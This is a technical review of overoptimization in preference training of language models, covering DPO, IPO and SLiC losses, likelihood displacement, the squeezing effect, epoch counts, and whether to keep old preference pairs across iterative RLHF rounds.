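In PPO, taking the lowest score from several reward models or penalizing their disagreement reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, with a weight of 0.01, stopped it without a notable loss of quality. With a single reward model, stopping it required a weight of 0.2, and the policy ended up significantly worse.

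These reward models had at most 1.3 billion parameters, and an ensemble of five takes about five times as much compute as one model to train and to score responses. The five models are also trained on the same pairs. If they all learn to favor long answers, a penalty for disagreement between their scores will not correct that bias.

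## Overfitting in direct preference optimization

Because DPO has no separate reward model, every further epoch on the preference labels changes the policy itself. Most recipes use one epoch, but the evidence for that choice is mixed. In one set of experiments, responses often began to worsen after a quarter of an epoch, while the chat model Zephyr performed best after three epochs.

### The DPO loss

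DPO measures how far the policy has moved from the frozen reference model on each response. For a prompt x with preferred response y_w and rejected response y_l, the gap between the two movements is

$$h = \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

and the loss on the pair is

$$\text{loss} = \ln\left(1+e^{-\beta h}\right)$$

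This is the Bradley–Terry loss for reward models, with the scaled margin βh in place of the difference between two scores. The constant β controls how strongly training keeps the policy close to the reference model.

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) shows that each update on a pair has a strength of β(1 − a), where a = 1/(1 + e^(−βh)) is the probability that the policy, treated as a reward model, gives to the label. With β at 0.1, the factor 1 − a shrinks as follows.

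| Scaled margin βh | Gap h | 1 − a |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 30 | 0.047 |
| 5 | 50 | 0.007 |

The gap is in nats, the units of natural logarithms, so each nat multiplies a ratio of probabilities by about 2.7. Even a gap of 50 nats can come from small changes to many tokens. If both responses have 200 tokens, the policy can reach that gap by raising each token's probability by about 12% in the preferred response and lowering it by about 12% in the rejected one.

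At a scaled margin of 5, the pair affects the model about 1/75 as strongly as it did at the start. Pairs that the model already separates well therefore have little effect in later epochs, but the gap keeps growing, as it does with reward models.

### Certain labels and the IPO loss

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) considers the extreme case in which people always prefer one response to another. The Bradley–Terry model can represent this preference only with an infinite reward gap, so the best policy gives the rejected response a probability of zero. Changing β makes no difference, because an infinite gap divided by any β is still infinite, and the pull towards the reference model therefore has no effect.

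Preference data often makes preferences look certain when they rarely are. If 80% of people would prefer the first response, a single label still makes the preference look unanimous. Even with three labels, there is a 51% chance that all three favor the first response.

A separate reward model offers some protection against overfitting, because developers regularize it or stop training before its score gaps become very large. With smaller gaps, the penalty for moving away from the reference model can still keep the policy close to it. Gheshlaghi Azar and his co-authors argue that DPO loses this protection by skipping the reward model.

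DPO overfitted in an experiment with three possible responses and one label for each pair, in which A beat B, B beat C and A beat C. After 18,000 updates, DPO had put essentially all the probability on A, whatever the value of β.

However, ordinary training stops long before the optimum, and until then β still matters. The earlier calculation for repeated training on a single pair also applies to DPO. When the step size times the number of steps reaches 100,000, the gap is about 69 nats with β at 0.1 and about 20 nats with β at 0.5, so the larger β keeps the policy much closer to the reference model.

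To give the gap a finite target, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimization (IPO), with the loss

$$\text{loss} = \left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

The constant τ plays the same role as β. When τ is 0.1, the target gap is 5 nats. If the gap grows beyond that, the next update on the pair narrows it, so repeating a pair does not push its gap towards infinity.

When two responses are equally likely under the reference model and one is always preferred to the other, the best DPO policy always chooses the preferred response. The best IPO policy chooses it 99.3% of the time at β = 0.1 and 62% at β = 1. Gheshlaghi Azar and his co-authors tested IPO only on problems with up to four possible responses, not on language models.

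IPO leaves several problems unsolved. For example, if a pair has only one label and that label is wrong, IPO trains the model toward a gap of the same size in the wrong direction.

The target is also relative to the reference model, so reaching it doesn't guarantee the right ranking, as *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out. Suppose the reference model is about 3,000 times as likely to write the rejected response, a difference of 8 nats. Moving 5 nats towards the preferred response brings the IPO loss to zero, but the policy is still 20 times as likely to write the rejected one.

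A further problem with both IPO and DPO is that they don't determine the probability of responses outside the dataset. If a dataset compares only two of three possible responses, IPO determines only the ratio between the probabilities of those two. For a target ratio of two to one, probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% fit the data exactly as well as 2%, 1% and 97%.

### Why the preferred response can become less likely

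Both losses depend only on the gap, so the policy can lower them while making both responses less likely. Suppose the preferred and rejected responses each start with a log-probability of −100 and end at −110 and −160, respectively. The gap has grown from zero to 50 nats, but the preferred response is about 22,000 times less likely than before.

This happens in ordinary one-epoch runs. The model card *zephyr 7b dpo qlora*, for a public LoRA version of Zephyr, reports a scaled margin of 0.66 and an average reward of −1.53 for rejected responses. The average reward for preferred responses must therefore be about −0.86. A negative reward means the policy typically gives them a lower probability than the reference model does.

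In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement and produced it with a single prompt and one-word answers. They trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 on average at its lowest point, and much of the lost probability went to "Yes".

The cause is how a model scores its next token. The last layer multiplies a stored vector for each token by a vector that represents the text so far. Training on this pair moves the text vector in the direction of "No" minus "Never". The subtraction removes much of what the two words share, including their negative meaning.

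A made-up example with two-entry vectors shows the result. The first entry measures agreement, and the second measures how common the word is as an answer.

| Token | Vector | Change in score after a step towards (1, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| No | (−1, 0.5) | −0.75 |
| Never | (−2, 0) | −2 |
| Yes | (1, 0.5) | +1.25 |

The direction (1, 0.5) is the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never". The step widens the gap between their scores by 1.25, as the label requires, but it lowers the score of "No" and raises the score of "Yes".

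For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity measure, the CHES score, from the model's internal representations. They sorted pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, by this score and trained on groups of 512. The more similar a group's paired responses were, the more probability the preferred responses lost. In the least similar group, the preferred responses became more likely. Edit distance, which counts the differing characters or words between responses, did not predict the drops in probability.

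Displacement can defeat the purpose of training. The team trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests, using pairs of its own responses. In over 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals. DPO lowered the share of training prompts the model refused from 74.4% to 33.4%, because training it to prefer one refusal over another moved probability away from refusals in general.

These experiments vary the similarity of the pairs, not the number of epochs. In ordinary instruction tuning, the lost probability may go to other good responses, which would explain why DPO often works well despite displacement.

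### What more epochs do to the rest of the distribution

Ren and Sutherland studied longer training and found another reason for the loss of probability, which they call the squeezing effect. Suppose that at some point in a rejected response, the model gives the most likely next token a probability of 90%, a reasonable alternative 9% and the rejected token 1%. Lowering the rejected token's score raises the score of every other token in proportion to its current probability. After a step of size 1, the most likely token is at 96%, the alternative at 4% and the rejected token at 0.2%. The alternative has lost more than half its probability even though no label marked it as rejected.

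DPO also pushes up the probability of the preferred response. But once the two responses diverge, this push and the downward push on the rejected response act on predictions in different contexts, so they no longer cancel neatly.

Repetition makes the squeezing worse. In SFT, updates shrink as the model learns the text, but in DPO the downward push stays strong even on a token that is already unlikely. The push weakens only through the factor β(1 − a), which shrinks as the margin grows. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) adds that the rejected response becomes less likely as training continues, which amplifies the squeezing in later updates.

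Ren and Sutherland trained several models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 pairs. In one experiment, they tracked the model's top-ranked token at each position of the preferred response. Over eight epochs of DPO, the total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63, while the preferred response, the rejected one and every rephrasing they tracked became less likely. The margin between preferred and rejected responses kept growing, so a developer who watched only the margin would have seen steady progress.

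The tokens that gain probability are the ones the model already predicted as most likely, which don't necessarily form a good response. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this concentration of probability could explain why some models start repeating phrases. The preferred response lost probability faster when SFT ran longer before DPO, since longer SFT concentrates the model's predictions.

### Falling win rates within one epoch

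In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) measured how these changes relate to response quality. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven values of β. GPT-4 compared each model's summaries with those in the dataset.

Besides DPO and IPO, they tested SLiC, whose loss is

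$$\text{loss} = \max(0,\, 1-\beta h)$$

SLiC stops training on a pair when the scaled margin reaches 1. The team's version of IPO has the same target, so its target for the unscaled margin is 1/β, twice the target in the original IPO paper.

With all three losses, win rates first rose and then fell as the policy moved further from the reference model. With a small β, which constrains the policy only loosely, most of the 6.9B runs did best within the first quarter of the epoch. Their win rates then declined while KL divergence kept rising.

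The 1B model deteriorated almost immediately and moved furthest from its reference model. IPO was less prone to this decline than the other losses, and the 6.9B model trained with IPO showed little or no decline in the comparison across values of β.

SLiC's results suggest that infinite gaps aren't the main cause. Its loss stops decreasing once a pair's scaled margin reaches 1, yet it did about as badly as DPO. A policy can apparently get worse through changes in the probabilities of responses outside the dataset, even when the gap on each training pair is limited.

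Neither the loss nor the policy's accuracy at ranking preference pairs was much use for choosing a checkpoint. Accuracy had little or no correlation with win rate for DPO and SLiC. The correlation was weak for IPO, and arose only because larger models had both higher accuracy and higher win rates.

The falling probability of preferred responses wasn't a reliable warning either, because win rates rose at first as that probability fell and declined only after a certain point. Rafailov and colleagues explain that SFT has often trained the reference model on the preferred responses, so any move away from that model tends to make those responses less likely.

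### Three epochs in Zephyr

Zephyr, an open chat model from Hugging Face, appears to contradict these results. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) trained Mistral 7B for one epoch of SFT, then ran DPO on about 64,000 UltraFeedback pairs with a β of 0.1, a batch size of 32 and a peak learning rate of 5e-7.

After one epoch of DPO, the model had perfect accuracy on its training pairs, which the team interpreted as strong overfitting. Even so, the final model, trained for three epochs, was the best. The table shows its scores on two chat benchmarks: MT-Bench, where GPT-4 rates responses from 1 to 10, and AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares them with those of an older OpenAI model.

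| DPO epochs | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| 1 | 7.00 | 86.1% |
| 3 | 7.34 | 90.6% |

Three epochs at this batch size come to about 6,000 updates. Longer DPO made the model worse if SFT had lasted more than one epoch. This fits Ren and Sutherland's finding that longer SFT makes the preferred response lose probability faster.

Zephyr's benchmark scores are limited evidence for training for three epochs. GPT-4 scored the responses in both the preference data and the benchmarks, so further epochs may partly have taught Zephyr to write responses that GPT-4 scores highly. Tunstall and colleagues also focused on helpfulness and did not assess safety, where Razin and his co-authors found the most serious displacement.

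### How both results can hold

The two experiments differ in almost every setting that affects how quickly a policy deteriorates.

| | Summarization experiments | Zephyr |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Pythia, 1 to 6.9 billion parameters | Mistral, 7 billion parameters |
| Task | Summarizing Reddit posts | General chat |
| β | Seven values | 0.1 |
| Longest DPO training | One epoch | Three epochs |
| Measure | GPT-4's preference over the dataset's summary | GPT-4's judgment of chat responses |

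The early declines occurred mainly in runs with a loose constraint. Zephyr was trained with a low learning rate and a single β, and it may not have passed its peak within three epochs. It also started from Mistral 7B, which is stronger than any of the Pythia models, and the weakest Pythia model deteriorated first. KL divergence would be a better basis than epochs for comparing the runs, but the Zephyr results don't include it.

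A model can keep improving after it reaches 100% training accuracy, because that requires only a positive margin on every pair. At a scaled margin of 1, a pair already counts as correct, but the gradient weight 1 − a is still 0.27, more than half its starting value. Later epochs can therefore still change the policy substantially, for better or worse.

The experiments show that accuracy on preference pairs is a poor basis for deciding when to stop training. Zephyr improved after its training accuracy reached 100%, and the summarization models got worse without a clear sign of it in their accuracy.

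Recent recipes mostly follow the one-epoch convention. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) lists DPO settings for eight open models, seven of which use one epoch, while SmolLM2-1.7B uses two. The study kept each model's settings fixed while changing the preference data, so it doesn't show whether another epoch would have helped.

### Choosing β, the learning rate and a stopping point

Of the remedies for overfitting, a larger β has the best direct evidence. In the summarization experiments, β determined how far the policy had moved by the end of training, and win rates declined earliest with smaller values. But win rates were also lower when the policy stayed too close to its starting point, so β can be too large.

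The same β also has a different effect in different versions of the loss. Seven of the eight recipes in *When Data is the Algorithm* use a β of 5, which is 50 times Zephyr's, but their loss divides each log-probability by the length of the response. For 200-token responses, this is equivalent to a β of 0.025 in ordinary DPO, which is less strict than Zephyr's.

The case for a lower learning rate is mostly theoretical. In the single-pair calculation, the gap depends on the step size times the number of steps, so halving the rate and doubling the epochs leaves the gap unchanged. A lower rate delays overfitting and gives the developer more checkpoints to choose from, but doesn't remove the cause. Zephyr was trained at a low rate and tolerated three epochs, which is consistent with this, but there was no run at a higher rate to show how much the low rate helped.

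Early stopping needs a better measure than validation loss or accuracy. A developer has to sample new responses from several checkpoints, including some from within the first epoch, and have people or a capable model judge them. A policy that must refuse harmful requests also needs a separate test of its refusals.

### Changing the loss or the data

Developers often add the SFT loss on the preferred response to the DPO loss:

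$$\text{loss} = \ln\left(1+e^{-\beta h}\right) - \alpha \ln \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

The second term, with weight α, penalizes a fall in the preferred response's probability. In the refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues, adding this term prevented the drop in refusals. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised the refusal rate further. A developer whose pairs often contain two similar responses may therefore gain more from filtering the data than from changing the loss.

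The SFT term also trains the model on the same preferred text in every epoch, which brings back the risk of memorization. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) reports that the term made training more stable but could cause overfitting on simple examples.

Label smoothing gives the DPO loss a finite optimum, as it does for reward models. With labels of 0.9, the loss is lowest at a gap of 22 nats when β is 0.1 and 4.4 nats when β is 0.5, so β affects the result even after unlimited training.

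Label smoothing in DPO has less experimental support than the SFT term. A related method, rDPO, corrects the loss for an estimated rate of flipped labels. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) notes that rDPO has theoretical guarantees when the errors are random. Neither method would correct a consistent bias, such as a preference for longer responses.

Other remedies weaken the downward push on the probability of rejected responses. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reduces this push when a rejected response is already very unlikely, and *MaPPO* (2025) softens it using prior knowledge about the responses. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) keeps the DPO loss but changes the optimizer so that training avoids directions in which the loss curves sharply.

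Ren and Sutherland instead run SFT on both the preferred and the rejected responses before DPO. Although this teaches the model to write responses that DPO will then discourage, it makes the rejected responses more likely before DPO starts, so pushing them down squeezes the other responses less.

They compared models with this preparation to models with ordinary SFT, giving both the same number of DPO epochs.

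| DPO epochs | Win rate judged by ChatGPT | Win rate judged by Claude |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 47% |
| 2 | 65% | 52% |
| 4 | 69% | 60% |
| 6 | 67% | 54% |

The prepared model was slightly worse before DPO but better at every later point. Each row of the table compares two models trained for the same time, so the table doesn't show that four epochs gave the best responses overall.

### A guarantee against overoptimization

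*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali et al., 2026) proposes PEPO, a method that relies on agreement between several policies. PEPO divides the preference pairs into separate subsets and trains a LoRA adapter on each with a modified DPO loss. Apart from a correction for each prompt, it then gives every response the lowest probability any adapter assigns it and rescales these values to sum to one.

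Suppose three adapters give one response probabilities of 20%, 18% and 1%, and another response 10%, 9% and 8%. Averaging them would favor the first response, at 13% to 9%. PEPO uses the minimums, 1% and 8%, so it is eight times as likely to choose the second. If a misleading label in one subset raises a response's probability, a low probability from an adapter trained on another subset can keep the minimum low. Coste and colleagues also used the lowest score in the reward model ensembles they tested, but they trained every member on the same pairs.

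PEPO's theoretical guarantee is that the amount of data it needs depends only on how well the data covers the good policy it is compared against, whereas for ordinary DPO the amount depends on coverage of all possible policies, including ones that favor responses nobody has labelled. PEPO therefore can't do badly merely because it rates an unfamiliar response highly.

Earlier work proved similar guarantees for DPO with an added SFT loss and for a version with a different penalty. Unlike PEPO's proof, those proofs assume that the developer knows the distribution that produced the responses, or has a model suitably related to it. That assumption is unrealistic for datasets such as UltraFeedback, which includes responses from proprietary models.

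The proof covers a simplified setting with a finite list of prompts and responses and no shared network weights. It also restricts the scaled margins to a fixed range, which excludes the infinite gaps described earlier. In experiments on language models with 7 to 34 billion parameters, Barla and colleagues found that PEPO consistently improved on DPO.

PEPO needs more computation to generate responses. In the exact version, one adapter generates a complete response, and the method accepts it with a probability that depends on the other adapters' agreement. If the adapters disagree about a prompt, the method may reject many responses before accepting one. A faster version combines the adapters' predictions token by token, but it only approximates the distribution in the proof.

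The theorem applies to policies that have fully optimized their modified losses within the allowed range. It therefore doesn't determine how many epochs a developer should use, and each adapter still needs a stopping rule based on the responses it generates.

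## Keeping or discarding old preference data between rounds

Developers often collect preference data in several rounds, using the latest policy to write the responses for each new batch of comparisons. By the third round, they have three batches and must decide whether to train on all of them or only the newest. Keeping the old pairs provides more labels at no extra cost, but a model can then train on the same pairs several times even if each round lasts only one epoch.

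### One round and its choices

A round starts with sampling, in which the current policy writes two or more responses to each prompt. People, or a reward model standing in for them, then label the better response. Finally, the developer trains on the labelled pairs, either directly with DPO or by training a reward model and using it to improve the policy. The new policy writes the responses for the next round. (*Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) calls each such round an epoch, although every round builds a new set of pairs.)

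In each round, the developer can train on only the newest pairs, all the pairs so far, or the newest pairs plus a selection of old ones. *SVSR* (2026), a method for teaching models to check their own reasoning about images, takes the third approach. It stores pairs in a buffer of limited size, adds new ones each round and can remove those that are outdated or no longer useful.

The developer also chooses whether to continue training the previous round's model or restart from the initial one, usually the SFT model. In a pipeline with a reward model, the developer makes this choice separately for the reward model and the policy.

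Some recipes also reuse prompts, sampling new responses to the same ones each round. According to *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026), however, iterative DPO typically splits the prompts so that each round uses different ones.

### How often the final model trains on each pair

Suppose a developer runs three rounds with 10,000 new pairs each, and every round trains for one epoch on the data it uses. The table shows how many times the final model has trained on each batch.

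| Data in each round | Starting model | Round 1 pairs | Round 2 pairs | Round 3 pairs | Total, counting repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All so far | Last round's | 3 | 2 | 1 | 60,000 |
| All so far | The first | 1 | 1 | 1 | 30,000 |
| Newest only | Last round's | 1 | 1 | 1 | 30,000 |
| Newest only | The first | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10,000 |

Continuing to train one model on accumulated data gives the oldest pairs the most weight. If each of three rounds adds 10,000 pairs and the model trains once per round on everything collected so far, it trains on 60,000 examples in total. Half come from the first round, whose responses are least like the current policy's, and only a sixth come from the newest. After six rounds, the model would have trained on the first batch six times. Training for two epochs per round would double all these counts.

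Restarting for a final run on all 30,000 pairs avoids the repetition. It saves no compute if the developer also restarts in every earlier round, since those runs still process 10,000 and 20,000 pairs. However, their repeated passes train models that the developer then discards.

Restarting from the first model and training on all the data uses each preference pair the same number of times as continuing from the latest model on each new batch, but in a different order. A model that is continued on new data has therefore still been trained on the old pairs. They are left out only if the developer restarts from the first model and trains on just the newest batch.

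### What old pairs can still teach

The argument for discarding old pairs is that they compare responses the policy no longer gives. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) points out that a policy can move far from its starting model. In Anthropic's 2022 reinforcement learning, the ratio of the trained policy's probability for a response to the starting model's averaged more than e²⁵, or about 70 billion, so the starting model would almost never have written the same text.

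In *AIPO*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained Mistral 7B with DPO on prompts from UltraFeedback, once with responses from various other models and once with its own. The same small reward model ranked both sets of responses. The win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, was 13.6% with the other models' responses and 17.6% with its own. Last round's pairs come from an earlier version of the same policy, whose responses are closer to the current ones than an unrelated model's are, so replacing those pairs would probably help less.

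Old pairs may also be too easy. Anthropic's final reward model correctly ranked 74% of held-out pairs from its oldest data, but only 67% of pairs from its latest policies. The model can therefore learn more from new pairs, although some of the difference may arise because people find new pairs harder to label correctly.

The case for keeping old data is strongest for reward models. If a reward model learns in the first round to penalise rude answers, the policy trained against it may give only polite ones. The second round then contains no comparisons of rude and polite answers, so a reward model trained on that round alone has no direct evidence against rudeness, and the policy may become rude again. This risk is greatest when the policy restarts from the SFT model, because it begins by writing the kind of responses that only the old pairs cover. Having more pairs also helps average out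 random labelling errors.

Such pairs are less useful for DPO, because it directly changes the probabilities of the two responses. If the policy has already stopped giving the rejected response, lowering its probability further mainly moves probability to the tokens the policy already favors. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect.

### Rounds at Anthropic and Meta

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that Anthropic's reward models in 2022 were less reliable at high scores, which the team attributed to a lack of data on very good responses. To address this, the team had crowdworkers compare responses from its best policies, mixed the new pairs with the existing ones, and trained new reward models and policies in each round. Because reinforcement learning makes a policy's responses less varied, the team also collected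 comparisons of responses from several checkpoints at once.

One experiment kept the dataset size fixed and compared about 44,000 pairs from the original dataset with a mixture of about 15,000 pairs from each of three sources: the original dataset, responses that a reward model had picked as the best of several samples, and policies trained in the rounds. Both runs used the same settings, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture. Replacing two thirds of the old pairs therefore helped. Both runs included some old pairs, so the experiment doesn't show whether the remaining third was still useful.

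Meta at first discarded old samples when training the Llama 2 chat model, then brought them back. *Llama 2* (2023) describes five successive versions of the model. For the early versions, the previous model wrote several answers to each prompt, a reward model picked the best, and Meta fine-tuned on the chosen answers. Meta fine-tuned version 3 only on samples from version 2. It was better overall but worse at some things, such as rhyming in poems.

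Each version also started from the base model, as in the last row of the table above, so samples from earlier rounds could influence version 3 only through the responses version 2 wrote. Meta then added the best samples from all earlier rounds, and reports that this considerably improved performance and restored the lost skills, but gives no figures. These samples were single responses to imitate, so this is evidence about forgetting in general more than about preference pairs.

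Meta kept even more data for its reward models, training them on its own comparisons from all rounds and on public datasets that compare other models' responses. The public data did no measurable harm, and Meta thought it might make the reward model harder to exploit.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that in each of six rounds, Meta trained the reward model on all the preference data available but ran DPO mainly on the latest batches, which came from the best models of earlier rounds. The paper's stated reason is that recent pairs are closer to what the policy being trained would write. For both the reward model and DPO, Meta dropped pairs in which annotators saw little difference between the responses.

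The old labels still affected the policy indirectly. Before DPO, Meta typically sampled 10 to 30 responses to each prompt and used the reward model to select the best one for SFT. A preference from the first round could therefore affect the demonstrations in the sixth. Dividing the data this way is sensible, but the paper doesn't compare it with running DPO on all the pairs.

### A direct comparison over four rounds

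*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) directly compared keeping old preference data with discarding it. The experiments used AlpacaFarm, a collection of 52,000 instructions for simulating training with human feedback. The policy was a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, and the reward models had 70 million or 160 million. A seven-billion-parameter reward model replaced human labellers and was also used to measure the true quality of the responses.

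In each of four rounds, the policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and the large model labelled which was better. The team trained a new reward model for five epochs, always from the same starting weights, and then trained the policy with 6,000 steps of PPO. Every 300 steps, they measured true reward on 2,000 held-out instructions. Most results are averages over eight random seeds.

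They varied the preference data, the reward function and the policy's starting point.

| Choice | Option | Result by the fourth round |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | All rounds | Highest true reward |
| Preference data | Equal share from each round, 1,000 pairs in total | Slightly better than the newest round alone |
| Preference data | Newest round only | Lowest of the three, but far better than a single round |
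| Reward function | Newest reward model | As good as averaging at the smaller size |
| Reward function | Mean score of all rounds' reward models | Close to keeping all the data, but only at the larger size |
| Reward function | Lowest score from any round's reward model | Close to keeping all the data, but only at the larger size |
| Reward function | One model with averaged weights | No clear gain over the newest model |
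| Policy's start | SFT model | Most reliable |
| Policy's start | Part of the way to the last policy | Steady improvement on average, but some runs never recovered |
| Policy's start | Last policy | Average true reward no higher than zero in rounds three and four |

In the comparison of datasets, the policy restarted from the SFT model and used only the newest reward model. After one round, true reward collapsed below zero once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats from its starting point. By the fourth round, true reward stayed positive with all three ways of combining the data. The advantage of keeping every pair was clearest between 50 and 200 nats.

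Most of that advantage probably comes from the number of pairs. In the fourth round, the reward model with all the data trained on 4,000 pairs for about 625 updates at a batch size of 32, while the other two trained on 1,000 pairs for about 156 updates. Including old pairs without enlarging the dataset helped only a little. Whether the sample contained each prompt exactly once also made little difference.

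A run with 4,000 new pairs in the fourth round would show whether old pairs are as useful as new ones. But it would need four times as many new labels, and the old ones are already paid for. For a developer with a fixed labelling budget, Wolf and colleagues provide good evidence for keeping the old pairs.

The results for the reward function suggest that saved reward models can partly replace saved data. Scoring with several models takes more compute, as it did with the ensembles that Coste and colleagues tested, but here each model was trained on responses from a different policy.

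When training used an equal share of data from each round, policies that restarted from the SFT model improved every time. Those that continued from the last policy overoptimized again in the second round and didn't recover, because damage from earlier rounds carried over. PPO's penalty measured distance from the policy at the start of the current round, so each round let the continued policy move further from the SFT model. Its responses also became less varied, which left less for later training to improve.

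The compromise starts each round at a point between the previous round's starting weights and its final ones:

$$\theta_{\text{start}}^{(k)} = (1-\eta)\,\theta_{\text{start}}^{(k-1)} + \eta\,\theta_{\text{end}}^{(k-1)}$$

Setting η to 1 continues training from the last policy, and setting it to 0 restarts from the SFT model every round. Intermediate values did better with the larger reward models, perhaps because those models caused less damage in the early rounds.

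No design removed overoptimization completely, and most gained little after the third round. Average scores also showed only part of the problem. Even in later rounds, the full distributions of scores from the small and large reward models diverged again as the policy drifted further.

These effects may differ in size in a production model. PPO's penalty was very weak, and the datasets differed most at distances well beyond the roughly 25 nats in Anthropic's experiment. The simulated labeller's preferences also stayed the same throughout. Developers revise their labelling instructions, and pairs labelled under old instructions may contradict the new ones. Those pairs are worth discarding or relabelling even if old pairs are generally useful.

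### Fresh pairs and extra passes in iterative DPO

Iterative DPO usually trains on the newest pairs, and *LegalDrill* (2026), a paper on legal reasoning in small models, describes the method that way. For example, *SAEExplainer* (2026), which trains a model to explain the internal features of language models, ran two rounds of DPO. The model from the first round generated all the pairs for the second round and served as its reference model.

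In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) compared adding a second round of training with using more data in the first. They trained Llama 2 70B Chat on the roughly 7,500 training problems of GSM8K, using a DPO loss with an added SFT term. In each round, the model wrote 30 solutions per problem, and they paired correct solutions with incorrect ones to get 55,000 to 60,000 pairs. Each round trained only on its own pairs and started from the previous model, which was also the reference model for DPO.

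Accuracy rose from 55.6% to 73.1% after one round, then to 78.0%, 81.1% and 81.6% after the second, third and fourth. Training for one round on twice as many pairs from the original model raised accuracy to 74.8%, compared with 78.0% for two rounds. Pairs from the updated model were apparently more useful than additional pairs from the old one.

The amount of training may explain part of the gap. Pang and colleagues allowed at most 5,000 updates of 16 pairs each per round, or 80,000 pairs. If the same limit applied to the larger dataset, that run stopped before finishing one epoch, while the two-round model could make up to 10,000 updates. Neither run trained on the first round's pairs together with the second's, so the experiment supports collecting new pairs but doesn't show that discarding old ones is better.

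Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) keeps the data from one previous round. The method, described in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024), needs no preference labels because the preferred response is always a demonstration from an SFT dataset and the rejected one is the model's own attempt at the same prompt. The team trained for two epochs in every round. They used 50,000 pairs in the first round, and in each of the next three they combined 50,000 new pairs with those from the round before.

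This produces a lot of hidden repetition. If all four rounds used the same prompts, as the published algorithm implies, the model trained on each demonstration 14 times in total, twice in the first round and four times in each later one. It trained on most of its own rejected responses four times.

The average score on six benchmarks rose by 2.66 points in the first round and 1.32 in the second. Training for more than two epochs on the first round's pairs did no harm, but it added little and never matched the second round. Both approaches repeated the demonstrations, so repeating them can't explain the difference. The second round also used new rejected responses, a larger dataset and a new reference model, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

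### How the reference model changes the effect of old pairs

Updating the reference model strengthens the training updates from old pairs. Suppose earlier training has raised a pair's scaled margin to 3, where its updates are about a tenth as strong as at the start. If the current policy then becomes the reference, the margin returns to zero and the updates return to their original strength. A developer who keeps old pairs and updates the reference can therefore push the same two responses further apart in every round.

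Dong and colleagues kept the SFT model as the reference model throughout. They trained Llama 3 8B for three rounds, each with 20,000 prompts and two epochs. Their published algorithm restarts from the SFT model each round and trains on all the pairs collected so far. In practice they continued from the previous round's model, and they report that this halved the training time with no loss of performance.

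Each continued round seems to have used only the new pairs, because continuing on all the data would have saved no time. Restarting on all the data takes 20,000 + 40,000 + 60,000 = 120,000 pairs per epoch over the three rounds, while training on only each new batch takes 60,000. The paper also says the two approaches use the same data in a different order. If this reading is right, the final model trained on every pair twice either way, and the order made no visible difference. However, the paper mentions this only briefly, as an implementation detail, and three rounds may be too few for forgetting to show.

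### Many small rounds or a few large ones

Shen and colleagues divided a fixed number of preference pairs into different numbers of rounds. Each round trained for one epoch on new pairs and updated the reference model, so the model never trained on the same pair twice. More rounds with fewer pairs each gave a higher peak score and more stable training. Very small rounds improved results only slightly further and made the pipeline harder to run efficiently, so the team chose 20,000 pairs per round, or about 78 updates at a batch size of 256.

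More frequent rounds keep the responses closer to the current policy, but they also reset the reference model more often, which lets the policy move further from where it started. The team suggests that both changes help. Repeating the comparison with a fixed reference model would show how much of the gain comes from fresher responses.

Repeated rounds also made responses much longer. In a single round, Mistral 7B's average response on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark was 2,198 characters after training on its own responses, compared with 1,623 after training on other models' responses. Increases in length can compound over several rounds, because each new set of pairs comes from the previous policy's longer responses. An increase of 10% per round would make responses 77% longer after six rounds. Replacing old pairs with new ones doesn't prevent this if the same reward model labels every batch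 and prefers longer responses.

Shen and colleagues suspect that the DPO loss contributes. The two responses in a self-generated pair are very similar, so the reward model has trouble ranking them, yet DPO still forces them apart. Their alternative changes the loss to

$$\text{loss} = \ln\left(1+e^{-\beta(h-\alpha s)}\right)$$

where s is the logarithm of how many times more likely the reference model is to write the preferred response than the rejected one, and α is a small constant. If the reference model already favors the preferred response, s is positive and the loss asks for a wider gap. If it favors the rejected one, s is negative and the update is weaker. Long responses usually have lower probabilities, so a preferred response that is longer than the rejected one tends to get a weaker update. Together with an SFT term, this loss gave better results than DPO at the same response length.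 Dong and colleagues addressed the same problem at the labelling step, by subtracting a length penalty from the reward model's score.

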